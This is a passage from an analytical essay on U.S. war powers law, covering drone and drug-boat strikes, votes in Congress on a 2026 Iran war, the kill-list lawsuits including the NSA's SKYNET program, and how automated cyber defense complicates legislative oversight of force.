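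Congress knew who had made the decision in this case and on what grounds. Koh had set out the reasoning in public. But no particular response had majority support in Congress.

### Dickinson's explanation

Laura Dickinson, a law professor, argues that new ways of fighting made Koh's theory possible. In *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, she describes how drones and contractors take over work that would otherwise put troops at risk. Official casualty figures stay low, partly because they leave out contractors, so a president faces weaker political consequences for acting without Congress. Lawyers can then argue that an operation with almost no American casualties is too small to be a "war" under the Constitution or "hostilities" under the 1973 law. Dickinson compares three air campaigns.

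| | Kosovo, 1999 | Libya, 2011 | Islamic State, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of drones | Surveillance and help with targeting | 145 strikes, almost half of all American strikes | About 15 percent of strikes, plus surveillance |
| Contractors | About three for every two American troops in the Balkans | A small presence, mostly after the air campaign | 41,900 working for the Pentagon in the region in July 2015 |
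| Administration's position on approval by Congress | Congress had approved the campaign by funding it | The operation was too limited to need approval | Earlier laws on al-Qaeda and Iraq already authorized it |
| Action in Congress | The House tied 213–213 on authorizing air strikes | Neither authorized nor stopped the operation | Passed no new authorization |

Libya fits her argument best. Armed drones allowed the administration to move its piloted aircraft into a supporting role that Koh could call limited, while the strikes continued until the day Qaddafi died. Kosovo shows how lawyers can change the use of a precedent. Clinton's lawyers had justified that campaign by citing the money Congress appropriated for it, but in 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel cited it as an example of limited risk. The office was making an argument about the Constitution, and it opposed Koh's reading of "hostilities".

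The campaign against the Islamic State fits less well, because it relied heavily on drones and contractors, yet the Obama administration did not claim that low risk exempted it from the 60-day rule. Dickinson says only that a later administration could now make that claim. The Reagan precedents are also a difficulty, because Reagan's lawyers read "hostilities" narrowly without armed drones and while Americans were dying. Low American losses are not new either. Fewer than 400 American troops died in the 1991 war against Iraq, more than half of them in accidents or from friendly fire, according to a Foreign Policy Research Institute article on military robots (2019).

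Presidents who use remote weapons do not have to take this position. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* lists attacks that presidents reported to Congress as hostilities although they put Americans at little risk. Clinton did so in 1998 after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan, Obama in 2016 after strikes on radar sites in Yemen, and Trump in 2017 and 2018 after strikes on Syria. Dickinson's evidence therefore shows that drones make the argument easier to defend, but a president still has to choose to make it. Koh conceded to senators that drones might be a reason to rewrite the War Powers Resolution.

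### The strikes on alleged drug boats

The Trump administration used a simpler version of the argument in 2025. On September 2, an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean killed nine people, and a second strike killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. The White House said the boat was smuggling drugs. It reported the attack to Congress two days later, so the 60 days ended on November 3. By then, the military had killed 65 people in 15 such strikes.

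Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. The administration would seek neither an extension nor approval from Congress, the Daily Herald reported. Explaining the administration's position, an unnamed senior official told reporters that the law had always been understood to concern "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025). Drones launched from naval vessels carried out most of the strikes, at distances too great for anyone on the boats to endanger an American.

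Only one of Koh's four limits clearly applies to the boat strikes. The United States was not supporting an ally's operation under a UN mandate, and the campaign had no obvious end. The risk of escalation was at least debatable, since Trump was also threatening to attack Venezuela. The Office of Legal Counsel had thought even Koh's four-part test too permissive in 2011, but in 2025 its head presented Congress with a broader exemption.

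The administration has a point under the 1975 definition, because people in a small boat who cannot shoot back are not exchanging fire. But that definition came from the executive branch two years after Congress passed the law. The administration also told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels, a claim meant to justify killing suspects instead of arresting them. It was therefore asserting an armed conflict while denying that there were hostilities. Just Security pointed out that this would have seemed odd to the Congress of 1973, which chose "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict".

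Congress has also struggled to obtain basic facts. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote twice in autumn 2025 to ask for the orders behind the strikes, any written legal opinions and a list of the groups the United States was supposedly in conflict with. By the end of October, they had received none of these. The legal memorandum on the strikes was still secret a year after the first one, according to Mother Jones' *Pete Hegseth's year of blowing up boats* (2026). The administration did, however, publish its opinion on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as Just Security noted.

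The military's announcements have become less specific too. Three of the early ones named a criminal organization, but by August 2026 they mentioned only "confirmed intelligence" of drug trafficking, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Condemned for 200+ Extrajudicial Killings After Yearlong Murder Spree at Sea*. The Pentagon's inspector general plans to examine whether commanders followed the normal targeting process, but not whether the strikes were legal, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026). None of these obstacles comes from automation. An official could explain why the military attacked a particular boat, but the administration has chosen not to.

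The campaign continued through 2026. A strike on November 30 killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). That brought the death toll to at least 250, according to Alaska Native News' *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing as Trump, Hegseth Continue ‘Murder’ Spree*. In the autumn of 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes, and Congress has not passed one since. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that a united Congress could end them through the NDAA.

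### Iran: the 60-day limit in an open war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. BusinessWorld (2026) reported that Trump formally notified Congress two days later, which put the 60-day deadline at May 1. By mid-May, the war had killed 13 American service members and injured 404, according to Now Georgia's *US Senate again rejects resolution to force authorization for Iran war*. With those casualties, the administration could not argue that the risk to American forces was too low for the war to count as "hostilities."

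The administration argued instead that the hostilities had stopped. On May 1, Trump declared that a ceasefire reached on April 7 had "terminated" them. Officials also said that the ceasefire had paused the 60-day clock and that the War Powers Resolution was unconstitutional anyway, as CBS News' *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers* reported. But both sides had carried out attacks since the ceasefire, and in May the United States was still attacking Iranian targets and blockading Iranian ports.

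Whether the ceasefire "terminated" hostilities or "paused" them determined how many days Trump had left once fighting resumed. April 7 was the 36th day after notification, so he would have 24 days left if the clock had paused and a new 60 if the hostilities had ended. Neither reading could cover the whole war. By July 23, the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) was describing a war that had escalated, and even a new 60-day period starting that day would have ended on September 21. After that, the administration had to either restart the clock again or rely on its claim that the law does not bind the president.

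Opponents of the war used the special procedures linked to the 1973 law to force more than a dozen votes. Their first attempt in the Senate won 47 votes, according to Just Security. The House rejected a resolution in April, when the Republican Brian Mast speculated that the count would be different after 60 days, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But few Republicans switched when the deadline came. Susan Collins of Maine voted yes on April 30, but the measure still failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). Another measure failed in mid-May.

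The opponents' first success came on May 19, when four Republicans helped move a joint resolution out of committee. The next day, House leaders postponed a scheduled vote on a similar measure, according to Scott Anderson's *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026). Another Senate attempt failed on June 16, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

In early June, the House passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities with Iran, and the Senate adopted it on June 23 (Michigan Public, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026). It was the first concurrent resolution under the War Powers Resolution to pass both chambers. The White House replied that the measure had no legal force, that it had passed only because two Republicans were absent, and that the hostilities had ended in April (Al-Monitor, 2026).

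The White House was probably right that the resolution could not by itself compel a withdrawal, given the *Chadha* decision on legislative vetoes. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* argues that the resolution still weakens the president's legal position, putting his authority at its "lowest ebb", a phrase from a 1952 Supreme Court opinion on presidents who act against the will of Congress. That would matter only if a judge took up the question, and no court has ever enforced the 60-day limit against a president. In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would introduce a resolution to sue the administration, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

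Trump rebuked the Republican supporters of the June resolution at a lunch the next day, and the joint resolution that had advanced in May then stalled. On July 23, the House passed a second concurrent resolution while the Senate rejected a similar measure. Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war* reports that the Senate voted down the House's July text in September. *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips* (Frudd, 2026) reports that a third House resolution reached the Senate after the midterm elections and also failed. A few senators decided most of these votes.

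| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Yes–no | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Senate | 47–50 | Joint resolution fails | Bloomberg Government |
| May 19 | Senate | 50–47 | Joint resolution leaves committee | Anderson |
| June 16 | Senate | 47–48 | Resolution fails to advance | Associated Press |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | First concurrent resolution adopted | Michigan Public |
| Mid-September | House | 220–204 | Third concurrent resolution adopted | Frudd |
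| September 24 | Senate | 49–50 | Second concurrent resolution fails | Scripps News |
| November 19 | Senate | 48–51 | Third concurrent resolution fails | Frudd |

The November vote was the first after elections in which voters punished Republicans partly over the war, yet Senate support for the measure fell. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had backed an earlier resolution, voted no. He told CBS News (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*) that the measure would not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress", and that he had already made that statement. A joint resolution would have gone to Trump, who could have vetoed it.

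Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will still lack the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, as Anderson explains in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026). They are therefore looking to attach limits on the war to bills that Trump needs. Government funding runs out on December 11, 2026, and on December 1, three Democratic senators proposed an amendment to the next spending bill that would bar money for the war until Congress authorizes it. According to The American Conservative's *The Democrats Prepare to Cave on Iran*, the amendment covers any military operation against Iran "irrespective of the intermittency thereof". This wording counters the executive's argument, made since 1993, that "intermittent military engagements" do not trigger the 60-day rule. The amendment also names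 the naval blockade.

The amendment would still allow forces to defend themselves. That could be a large exception, because Central Command describes most of its operations against Iran as self-defense. Democrats are divided over tactics. Gulf News' *Democrats reluctant to risk US shutdown over Iran war funding* reported that some senators who oppose the war do not want to risk a government shutdown over it. In early December it was unclear whether the amendment would get into the bill.

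### Would autonomous weapons start the clock?

Suppose the Navy stations 200 autonomous boats in a strait and activates them with instructions to sink minelayers. Over the next 90 days, the boats destroy 40 vessels and kill 300 people, while the nearest American is 500 miles away.

This would not count as hostilities on day one or day 90 under the view officials took of the drug-boat strikes, because no American would ever be in harm's way. It would be harder to exempt under Koh's test. No troops would be exposed, but sinking 40 ships is not obviously a use of limited means, and the country that lost them might well retaliate. Under the 1973 House report, hostilities would begin with the first attack at the latest, and perhaps when the boats took up position against an enemy.

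The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026) lists other arguments that administrations have tried and that lawyers could use again. One is "salami slicing", or treating a series of strikes as separate operations, each with a new clock. Another is that forces already in an area before the fighting were never "introduced" into hostilities. That argument would fit autonomous boats that had waited in the strait for months. A lawyer might add that a boat without a crew is not part of the "United States Armed Forces" at all. This claim looks weak, because presidents have reported cruise-missile strikes as hostilities and a cruise missile has no crew either.

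Most of this is also true of remotely piloted drones. Autonomy would mainly change the scale. Dickinson reports that keeping one Predator or Reaper on patrol around the clock can take up to 350 people, so 100 such patrols could take up to 35,000. In 2015, the Air Force announced that its drone pilots were overworked. A military that needed far fewer people per weapon could sustain a much larger campaign without the personnel and budget requests that now draw Congress's attention. Weapons that respond to an attack by themselves would also make it harder to say when a president had decided to fight.

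The law's text and history give good reasons to reject the premise that danger to American troops defines hostilities. The law does not mention casualties. It applies when forces enter hostilities and even when hostilities are only imminent, and a crew that fires a missile from a safe distance is taking part in an attack in any ordinary sense. Clement Zablocki, one of the law's main authors, said that the executive's insistence on bombing Cambodia had helped the law pass, so he can hardly have meant to exempt air strikes. A test based only on American losses also gives no weight to the 250 or more people killed on the boats.

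A more practical objection is that an enemy who cannot reach the weapon can retaliate against a base, an embassy or a tanker instead. At least against a state like Iran, the safety of the crew that launches a strike is little guide to the danger of the war that may follow. A small boat's crew cannot retaliate this way, so the boat strikes are the easiest case for the administration and a poor model for most others.

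The Iran war also suggests that the definition of "hostilities" matters less than lawyers on either side assume. By the time the deadline passed, the war had killed Americans, raised fuel prices and become unpopular. The administration found another reason to ignore the deadline. Its opponents could not assemble a majority large enough to bind it, and a better definition would not have given them the votes.

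The war's opponents lost most of their votes on Iran, but the law still let them force senators to vote 14 times by late September. The special procedures they used apply to resolutions on removing forces from "hostilities". Just Security warns that if strikes from a safe distance do not qualify, the executive may argue that a resolution against them is defective. In a campaign fought entirely by machines, opponents might lose even the chance to force a vote.

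## The kill-list lawsuits: why courts have not reviewed how targets are chosen

Members of Congress could vote on the war with Iran, but people who believe the United States is trying to kill them, and the families of people it has killed, have had to go to court. Between 2010 and 2017, they filed four lawsuits in Washington over drone strikes and "kill lists". "Kill list" is the informal name for the list of people whom officials may kill or capture under the 2001 law that authorized force after the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion on "Kill List"*.

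Federal judges dismissed all four suits without deciding whether the government had chosen a target lawfully, mostly because of barriers that face anyone who sues over a military strike. Only one plaintiff's claim clearly involved an algorithm. The journalist Ahmad Zaidan had evidence that software had flagged him as a suspected terrorist, but he could not show that anyone had put him on a kill list as a result.

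### A father sues before and after the strike

Anwar al-Aulaqi, a Muslim cleric from New Mexico, had American and Yemeni citizenship. By 2010, he was hiding in Yemen and calling for "jihad against the West". Newspapers were reporting that the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command had each put him on a kill list. His father, Nasser, sued the president, the defense secretary and the CIA director. He wanted an order forbidding them to kill his son unless his son posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent threat" that only lethal force could stop. He also wanted to know how the government decided which citizens to target. The government would neither confirm nor deny that al-Aulaqi was on a list.

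In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit, partly because the father, Nasser, lacked standing. A relative can sue as someone's "next friend" only if that person cannot come to court and the relative is truly dedicated to his interests. Bates found that Nasser had shown neither, according to Georgetown Law's summary, *al-Aulaqi v. Obama (D.D.C. Dec. 7, 2010) (dismissing suit)*. The government had said it could not lawfully use lethal force against al-Aulaqi if he surrendered peacefully, and al-Aulaqi had announced he "will never surrender".

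Bates also held that the case raised a political question. To apply the father's test, he would have had to decide how closely al-Aulaqi worked with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, whether that branch belonged to the enemy Congress had authorized the president to fight, how great the danger was, and whether anything short of a missile would remove it. Quoting an earlier decision, he wrote that courts have "no covert agents, no intelligence sources, and no policy advisors". The father conceded that no judge could review a strike in real time, and proposed that the court punish violations afterwards.

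Bates called the result "somewhat unsettling". He asked why the government needs a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but not to kill one. He denied that he had let the president kill any American at will, stressing that the director of national intelligence had publicly described al-Aulaqi as an operational member of a terrorist group. *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (Opinio Juris, 2010) argued that this limit was worthless, since a president who wanted to avoid review of other killings need only "keep his mouth shut".

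Judges examine secret intelligence when prisoners at Guantanamo Bay challenge their detention. Bates said those cases were different because the Constitution gives courts a role in detention, and because the judge reviews something the government has already done. The second reason seemed to leave room for a lawsuit after a strike.

On September 30, 2011, a drone killed al-Aulaqi and Samir Khan, another American in the same vehicle. Two weeks later, a strike reportedly aimed at an Egyptian killed at least seven people at or near an open-air café, including al-Aulaqi's teenage son, Abdulrahman. Nasser and Khan's mother sued Leon Panetta, the former CIA director, and other officials for damages. President Obama and his attorney general acknowledged the strikes in 2013, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove who had fired.

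In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the same court declined to follow Bates on the political question. She wrote that the power to wage war does not give the government "carte blanche" to take a citizen's life without any judicial review. She found a plausible claim that officials had violated al-Aulaqi's Fifth Amendment right to due process. But no statute allowed damages for that violation, and the Supreme Court has rarely let people sue federal officers for constitutional violations without such a statute. It first did so in *Bivens* (1971). Because the Court had extended that ruling to only two other situations, and never to the military or national security, Collyer left any remedy to Congress.

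The families of the two bystanders, Khan and Abdulrahman, lost at an earlier step. Officials had not meant to kill either of them, so the families were alleging only carelessness, which does not violate the Fifth Amendment.

The father had therefore sued too early for Bates and too late for Collyer. Neither decision depended on technology. Officials knew al-Aulaqi by name, and there was strong evidence that he was dangerous. The man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in 2009 told the FBI that al-Aulaqi had approved the attack. A court would find it harder to review the choice of a target whom nobody has identified.

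### The Khashamir strike in American and German courts

On August 29, 2012, the imam Salem bin Ali Jaber met three strangers in the Yemeni village of Khashamir. He had preached against al-Qaeda there five days earlier and was afraid of the men, so he brought Waleed bin Ali Jaber, a local policeman. Four missiles killed all five men. A Yemeni security official later offered the family $100,000, which he said came from the United States. He retracted that statement when Salem's relative Faisal asked him to put it in writing.

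The family alleged that this was a "signature strike", an attack on unidentified people whose behavior looks suspicious in their metadata. Metadata are records about communications, such as who called whom, when and from where, but not their content. The family argued that the drone crew could have struck the three strangers earlier on an empty road, or that Yemeni forces could have arrested them at a checkpoint. They asked the court to declare that the strike had violated international law.

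The D.C. Circuit dismissed *Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017) as a political question in an opinion by Judge Janice Rogers Brown. She was bound by *El-Shifa* (2010), in which the owners of a Sudanese factory had sued over an American cruise missile attack. The court held in that case that judges may decide purely legal questions, such as whether the government had authority to act, but not whether an attack was wise. The bin Ali Jabers claimed that the strike had no urgent military purpose and put civilians at excessive risk, and Brown considered these to be questions about the wisdom of the strike.

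At that stage of a lawsuit, judges must accept the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. Better evidence about the software would not have changed the outcome, because the family lost even though the judges assumed that the targets had been chosen using metadata and that the crew had waited until civilians joined them.

Brown then took the unusual step of writing a separate opinion criticizing the rule she had just applied. She thought *El-Shifa* made sense for a rare decision about a singular threat, but not for a standard procedure that the government would repeat "hundreds if not thousands of times". She suspected that technology had made the doctrines that keep judges out of such cases "largely obsolete", and asked, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?" She wrote that the executive's own review boards work in secret and that presidents are slow to appoint their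 members. Congressional oversight, she added, "is a joke—and a bad one at that", because the committees are too big, complain that briefings are too thin and then leak what they learn.

Brown offered little evidence for that description of Congress. The Obama administration said it had told the oversight committees in February 2010 that it had approved lethal force against al-Aulaqi, well over a year before it killed him. If so, some members knew about the most controversial target of the period in time to object. It is not publicly known whether they questioned the decision.

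Lawfare, a site on national security law, questioned Brown's conclusion that judges had done all they were permitted to do. Brown herself noted that courts in other countries, notably Israel's, have been willing to rule on targeted killing. The American political question doctrine is also less settled than her opinion suggests. Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, pointed out in *El-Shifa* that the Supreme Court had used it to dismiss a case only twice in 50 years.

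Faisal and other relatives of the dead also sued in Germany. The American air base at Ramstein has a satellite relay station that passes signals between drone crews in the United States and aircraft over Yemen. The relatives argued that Germany's constitution obliged the German government to protect their lives, and so to stop the Americans from using Ramstein for unlawful strikes. They did not ask German judges to rule against the United States.

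In 2019, a court in Münster partly agreed. It ordered the government to check whether strikes that relied on Ramstein complied with international law and, if necessary, to press the United States to comply. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2020, finding the government's diplomatic contacts with Washington sufficient.

On July 15, 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against the relatives, but it recognized a duty that could matter in later cases. It held that Germany has a general responsibility to help uphold fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even for foreigners abroad. This responsibility becomes a specific duty to protect people when there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that another state is systematically violating international law.

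The judges did not decide whether the relay station was a sufficient connection, because they found no serious danger of systematic violations. A single unlawful strike on Khashamir would not have been enough to establish that danger. The judges gave the German government considerable leeway in assessing American practice, and held that the American criteria for telling lawful targets from civilians were at least defensible.

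The family lost in both countries, and judges in both deferred to the executive. But German courts spent a decade on the substance of the complaint, while American judges held that they had no power to consider it. The German case was easier to hear because it concerned Germany's duties to the family, not whether the court's own military had attacked the right people. The German test may also suit algorithmic targeting, because one badly set threshold can cause the same error in many strikes. Claimants would still need information about those strikes, and the United States keeps most of it secret.

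### Two journalists and SKYNET

Ahmad Zaidan, a citizen of Syria and Pakistan, had worked for Al Jazeera for more than 20 years and had interviewed Osama bin Laden before September 11, 2001. In 2015, the news site The Intercept published slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA). The slides described SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for people who might be carrying messages for al-Qaeda.

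Analysts gave the software examples of phones that known couriers had used. It learned which patterns of calling and travel set those phones apart, and scored millions of other phones by how closely they matched. Zaidan had one of the highest scores. One slide labeled him a member of al-Qaeda and also noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Courthouse News reported that he blamed the program for his designation as an al-Qaeda courier. His calls and travel may in fact have resembled a courier's, since a reporter who interviews militants visits some of the same places and calls some of the same people.

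Critics have focused on the program's errors. The opinion article *How Do You Get Off the US "Kill List"?* repeats an estimate by the technology site Ars Technica that SKYNET would produce 99,000 false positives. The estimate applies a 0.18 percent error rate, which the NSA reported for one version of the software, to 55 million phones. The NSA reported a rate of 0.008 percent for another version, which would produce about 4,400 false positives. Both versions missed half of the known couriers. Even 4,400 false positives would probably far outnumber the real couriers, so the output was useful only as leads for people to check. These error rates came from tests, and nobody has shown publicly that the United States attacked anyone because of a SKYNET score.

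Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist reporting on rebels in Syria, sued in March 2017. Zaidan argued that because SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, he must be on the kill list too. The government objected that he could not rely on a leaked document that it treated as classified. In June 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*, Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let him use the document and accepted that his name was on SKYNET's list. But she held that he lacked standing because he had shown no link between that list and the kill list, and had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on SKYNET's list. He did not appeal.

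Her reasoning was fair given the evidence she had, because an agency might flag someone in order to watch him, question him or rule him out. But only the government knew how it had used the scores, and Zaidan could not demand that information until he had established standing.

Kareem relied on five near misses in the summer of 2016. Two strikes hit his news organization's office in Idlib, and another hit a place near Aleppo that he had just left. A fourth, which he attributed to a Hellfire missile from a drone, destroyed one of the organization's vehicles and overturned the truck he was sitting in nearby. The fifth blast came within yards of his car.

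Collyer accepted that Syrian forces might have carried out these attacks, but held that Kareem's explanation only had to be plausible, not the most likely one. She dismissed three of his six counts as political questions. The three that survived were constitutional claims that the government had denied him notice and a hearing, interfered with his work as a journalist, and tried to take his life without due process.

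Kareem won at this stage largely because of where the government made its decisions. Under guidance that Obama issued in 2013, defense and intelligence agencies nominated targets and senior officials reviewed them in Washington. If the target was an American, the president made the final decision. Collyer reasoned that Kareem wanted to tell officials who were following a known procedure, before they acted, that they had the wrong man, and was not asking her to second-guess a commander on a battlefield.

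The two sides then spent two months trying to settle. The government agreed to review a written statement from Kareem, in case it had decided or was considering whether to target him. He declined and asked to see the government's information first so that he could rebut it. When the talks failed, he asked the court to order the government to disclose whether it had targeted him and why, what process it had used, and whether it had tried to kill him in the five strikes. The acting defense secretary and the director of national intelligence invoked the state secrets privilege.

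In September 2019, Collyer upheld the privilege in *Kareem v. Haspel* in the district court. The officials argued that a person who learned he was a target could change his habits to avoid attack or capture, and that confirming what the government knew about someone could expose its sources. The argument is serious because, if the government reassured everyone who was not on the list, anyone it didn't reassure could infer that he was a target.

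Kareem suggested that lawyers with security clearances could see the evidence, as they do in some criminal trials. Collyer replied that criminal defendants have this protection because the government can always drop the charges to keep its secrets. Someone who sues the government does not have this protection, and once a judge accepts the privilege, even a threat to the plaintiff's life cannot outweigh it. An American on trial for terrorism can therefore have a better chance of seeing the evidence than one the government may be trying to kill. Without the secret information, Kareem could not prove that he was a target, and Collyer dismissed the case.

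The D.C. Circuit threw out that ruling in January 2021 but dismissed the case for a different reason. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Judge Karen Henderson (2021) held that Kareem had never had standing. He had to plausibly allege both that the United States had carried out at least one of the strikes and that it had targeted him personally, and Henderson found that he had done neither.

Several armies and militias were fighting around Aleppo and Idlib that summer, and Syria and Russia were bombing rebel areas. Kareem's lawyer conceded that he could not be certain the missile was a Hellfire. It had hit a vehicle Kareem was not in, and other people were present at every strike. Henderson thought the Syrian government, which had killed other journalists, was the more likely attacker. She warned that if Kareem could sue, so could almost anyone who had a phone, had some contact with militants, and had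 been near several explosions in a war zone.

FindLaw reported the opposing argument that whoever hit his office and his vehicles twice each must have been aiming at them. The repeated strikes make an accident less likely, but they do not show who fired. Henderson probably had the stronger argument on these facts. As a general rule, though, her standard is nearly impossible to meet, because a person under fire can rarely identify who launched the missile, and the agencies that know can refuse to answer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021, according to *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021) by Reprieve, a human rights group that had campaigned for him.

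### What algorithms would make harder

Most of these obstacles do not come from the use of machines. Kareem would have had the same trouble proving who fired if a human informant had reported him. But algorithmic selection makes four problems worse.

- **Knowing that one is a target.** Kareem wanted notice and a hearing. The government cannot notify someone it knows only as a phone number or a pattern of behavior.
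- **Connecting a score to a strike.** Zaidan's problem would grow if several programs each contributed a score and analysts combined them, since no single list would settle who was in danger.
- **Showing more than carelessness.** Suppose officials kill a stranger because software confused his phone with a militant's. They meant to kill the person holding the phone, but they were wrong about who he was. If a court saw this as negligence, his family's constitutional claim would fail as Abdulrahman al-Aulaqi's did.
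- **Finding a decision that a court can review.** Three of Kareem's counts survived in 2018 because senior officials in Washington decided by a known procedure. If software proposed targets around the clock at a field headquarters, a plaintiff would lose that argument.

Software could also help plaintiffs. Without SKYNET's list, Zaidan would have had even less evidence. An agency can measure a program's error rate, which it can rarely do for an analyst's hunch. Without deciding whether a particular strike was wise, a judge could ask whether the agency had tested the program at all. That inquiry would partly answer Brown's complaint about standard procedures.

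But the judge would need a legal standard to apply. Collyer refused to enforce the 2013 guidance because it set out steps for officials to follow but no test that a target had to meet, and because it expressly gave nobody a right to sue. Directive 3000.09 would be no easier for a court to apply.

In a related area, Congress has given courts a standard they can apply. Before the State Department can designate a foreign terrorist organization, it must find that the group is foreign, engages in terrorist activity and threatens American security. The group then has 30 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review. The judges examine the first two findings and leave the third to the executive, so they can check the facts without taking over national security policy. The government publishes these designations, so groups know when they have something to challenge. But people on a secret kill list usually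 don't know they are on it, which is one reason some reformers have proposed a special court that would hear the government's evidence in private.

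## Automated cyber operations and missile defense: when a machine could start or widen a conflict

The officials in the kill-list cases knew the target when they ordered a strike, but a government can also authorize force months ahead and leave the timing, and sometimes the target, to software. A program that defends a military network may have to respond to an attack within seconds. An interceptor in orbit may have to head for a missile within a minute or two of its launch. A state could therefore use force abroad before any of its officials knew about the attack it was responding to.

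Erskine and Miller call this automated self-defense. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) uses a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet at the border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and both robots open fire in less than a second. A dozen soldiers are dead or injured before either government has chosen to fight.

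Cyber operations are closer than ground robots to the point where a machine could start or widen a conflict. Deeks (2020) reports in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that a Pentagon tool called Tutelage was already inspecting three million packets of data per second on an unclassified network to block attacks. Tutelage is purely defensive, but the Pentagon had also paid for a project, Voltron, to find, repair and exploit software flaws automatically, and the National Security Agency had reportedly sought a system that would retaliate by itself.

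### A response in five seconds

Suppose that in March a president approves a standing order. If malware attacks the control systems of an American base, software may disable the computers that are directing the attack. To make this possible, American operators hide implants, which are dormant programs that they can set off later, in foreign networks that hackers have used before. One night in September, the following happens (in Washington time):

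- 2:14:00 a.m. Malware begins to shut down the power at an American air base in the Pacific.
- 2:14:03. The defensive software compares the malware with earlier attacks and attributes it to the armed forces of country B. The score is above the threshold for a response.
- 2:14:05. The software sets off an implant in a data center in B, and the attack on the base stops.
- 2:15. The data center also helps to run B's electricity grid, which the American planners did not know. Transformers burn out, and eleven hospital patients die in the blackout.
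- 2:17. A duty officer at Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, reads an alert. It reports both the attack and the completed response.
- 2:40. The secretary of defense hears of the incident, but not of the hospital.
- 3:30. B's leaders conclude that the United States has attacked their grid. They know nothing about the malware, because a third country sent it through their servers.
- 4:10. B fires missiles at the air base and kills 20 Americans.

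A congressional committee then asks who began it. The third country sent the malware, and B's leaders ordered the missiles. On the American side, the president signed the order, a team planted the implant without learning what else the data center did, and an engineer or officer set the threshold. With full access, an investigator could name all these people, but would find no American who decided that night to damage B's grid, or who even knew the base was under attack when the damage began.

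The elements of this scenario are realistic. Deeks noted in a 2020 article that attackers often hide their identity by working through other people's servers, and that a third state might deliberately provoke two rivals' automated systems into fighting each other. A human operator with the same standing order could have made the same mistake, although the operator could also have called someone before acting. Part of the problem is therefore delegating the decision in advance, whether to a person or a machine.

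### Information, time and later review

A legislature needs knowledge of what the executive is doing, time to consider it, and the means to check it afterwards. Deeks argues that autonomous cyber tools reduce all three.

Budget laws rarely describe weapons in detail, so members of Congress may not learn that a system exists, or may not understand it if they do. A similar problem arose in surveillance. In 2013, the director of national intelligence explained that the NSA had misdescribed its collection of phone records to the court that supervised it, partly because different parts of the agency did not share an understanding of how the system worked. If the people who operate a system miss such errors, legislators are unlikely to catch them.

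The loss of time is more fundamental, since speed is the reason for automating the response. Once a tool can leave its owner's network and do serious harm, nobody can consult Congress about a particular use of it. Constitutional rules on war don't help much either. Hardly any cyber operation would be large enough to need advance approval under the U.S. executive branch's reading of the Constitution. Germany and Sweden require approval by law or by parliament before the government sends forces abroad, except in emergencies, but a cyberattack doesn't involve sending forces abroad.

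Afterwards, investigators would have to reconstruct an exchange between computers and explain it to politicians. Journalists could not visit a battlefield or interview soldiers about what they saw. In the September example, half the evidence would be on burned-out equipment in a hostile country. Deeks concedes that software might be easier to audit than a person if legislatures insisted on programs whose outputs people can explain. The tapes from the *Vincennes* support her point, since investigators could use them to correct the crew's account.

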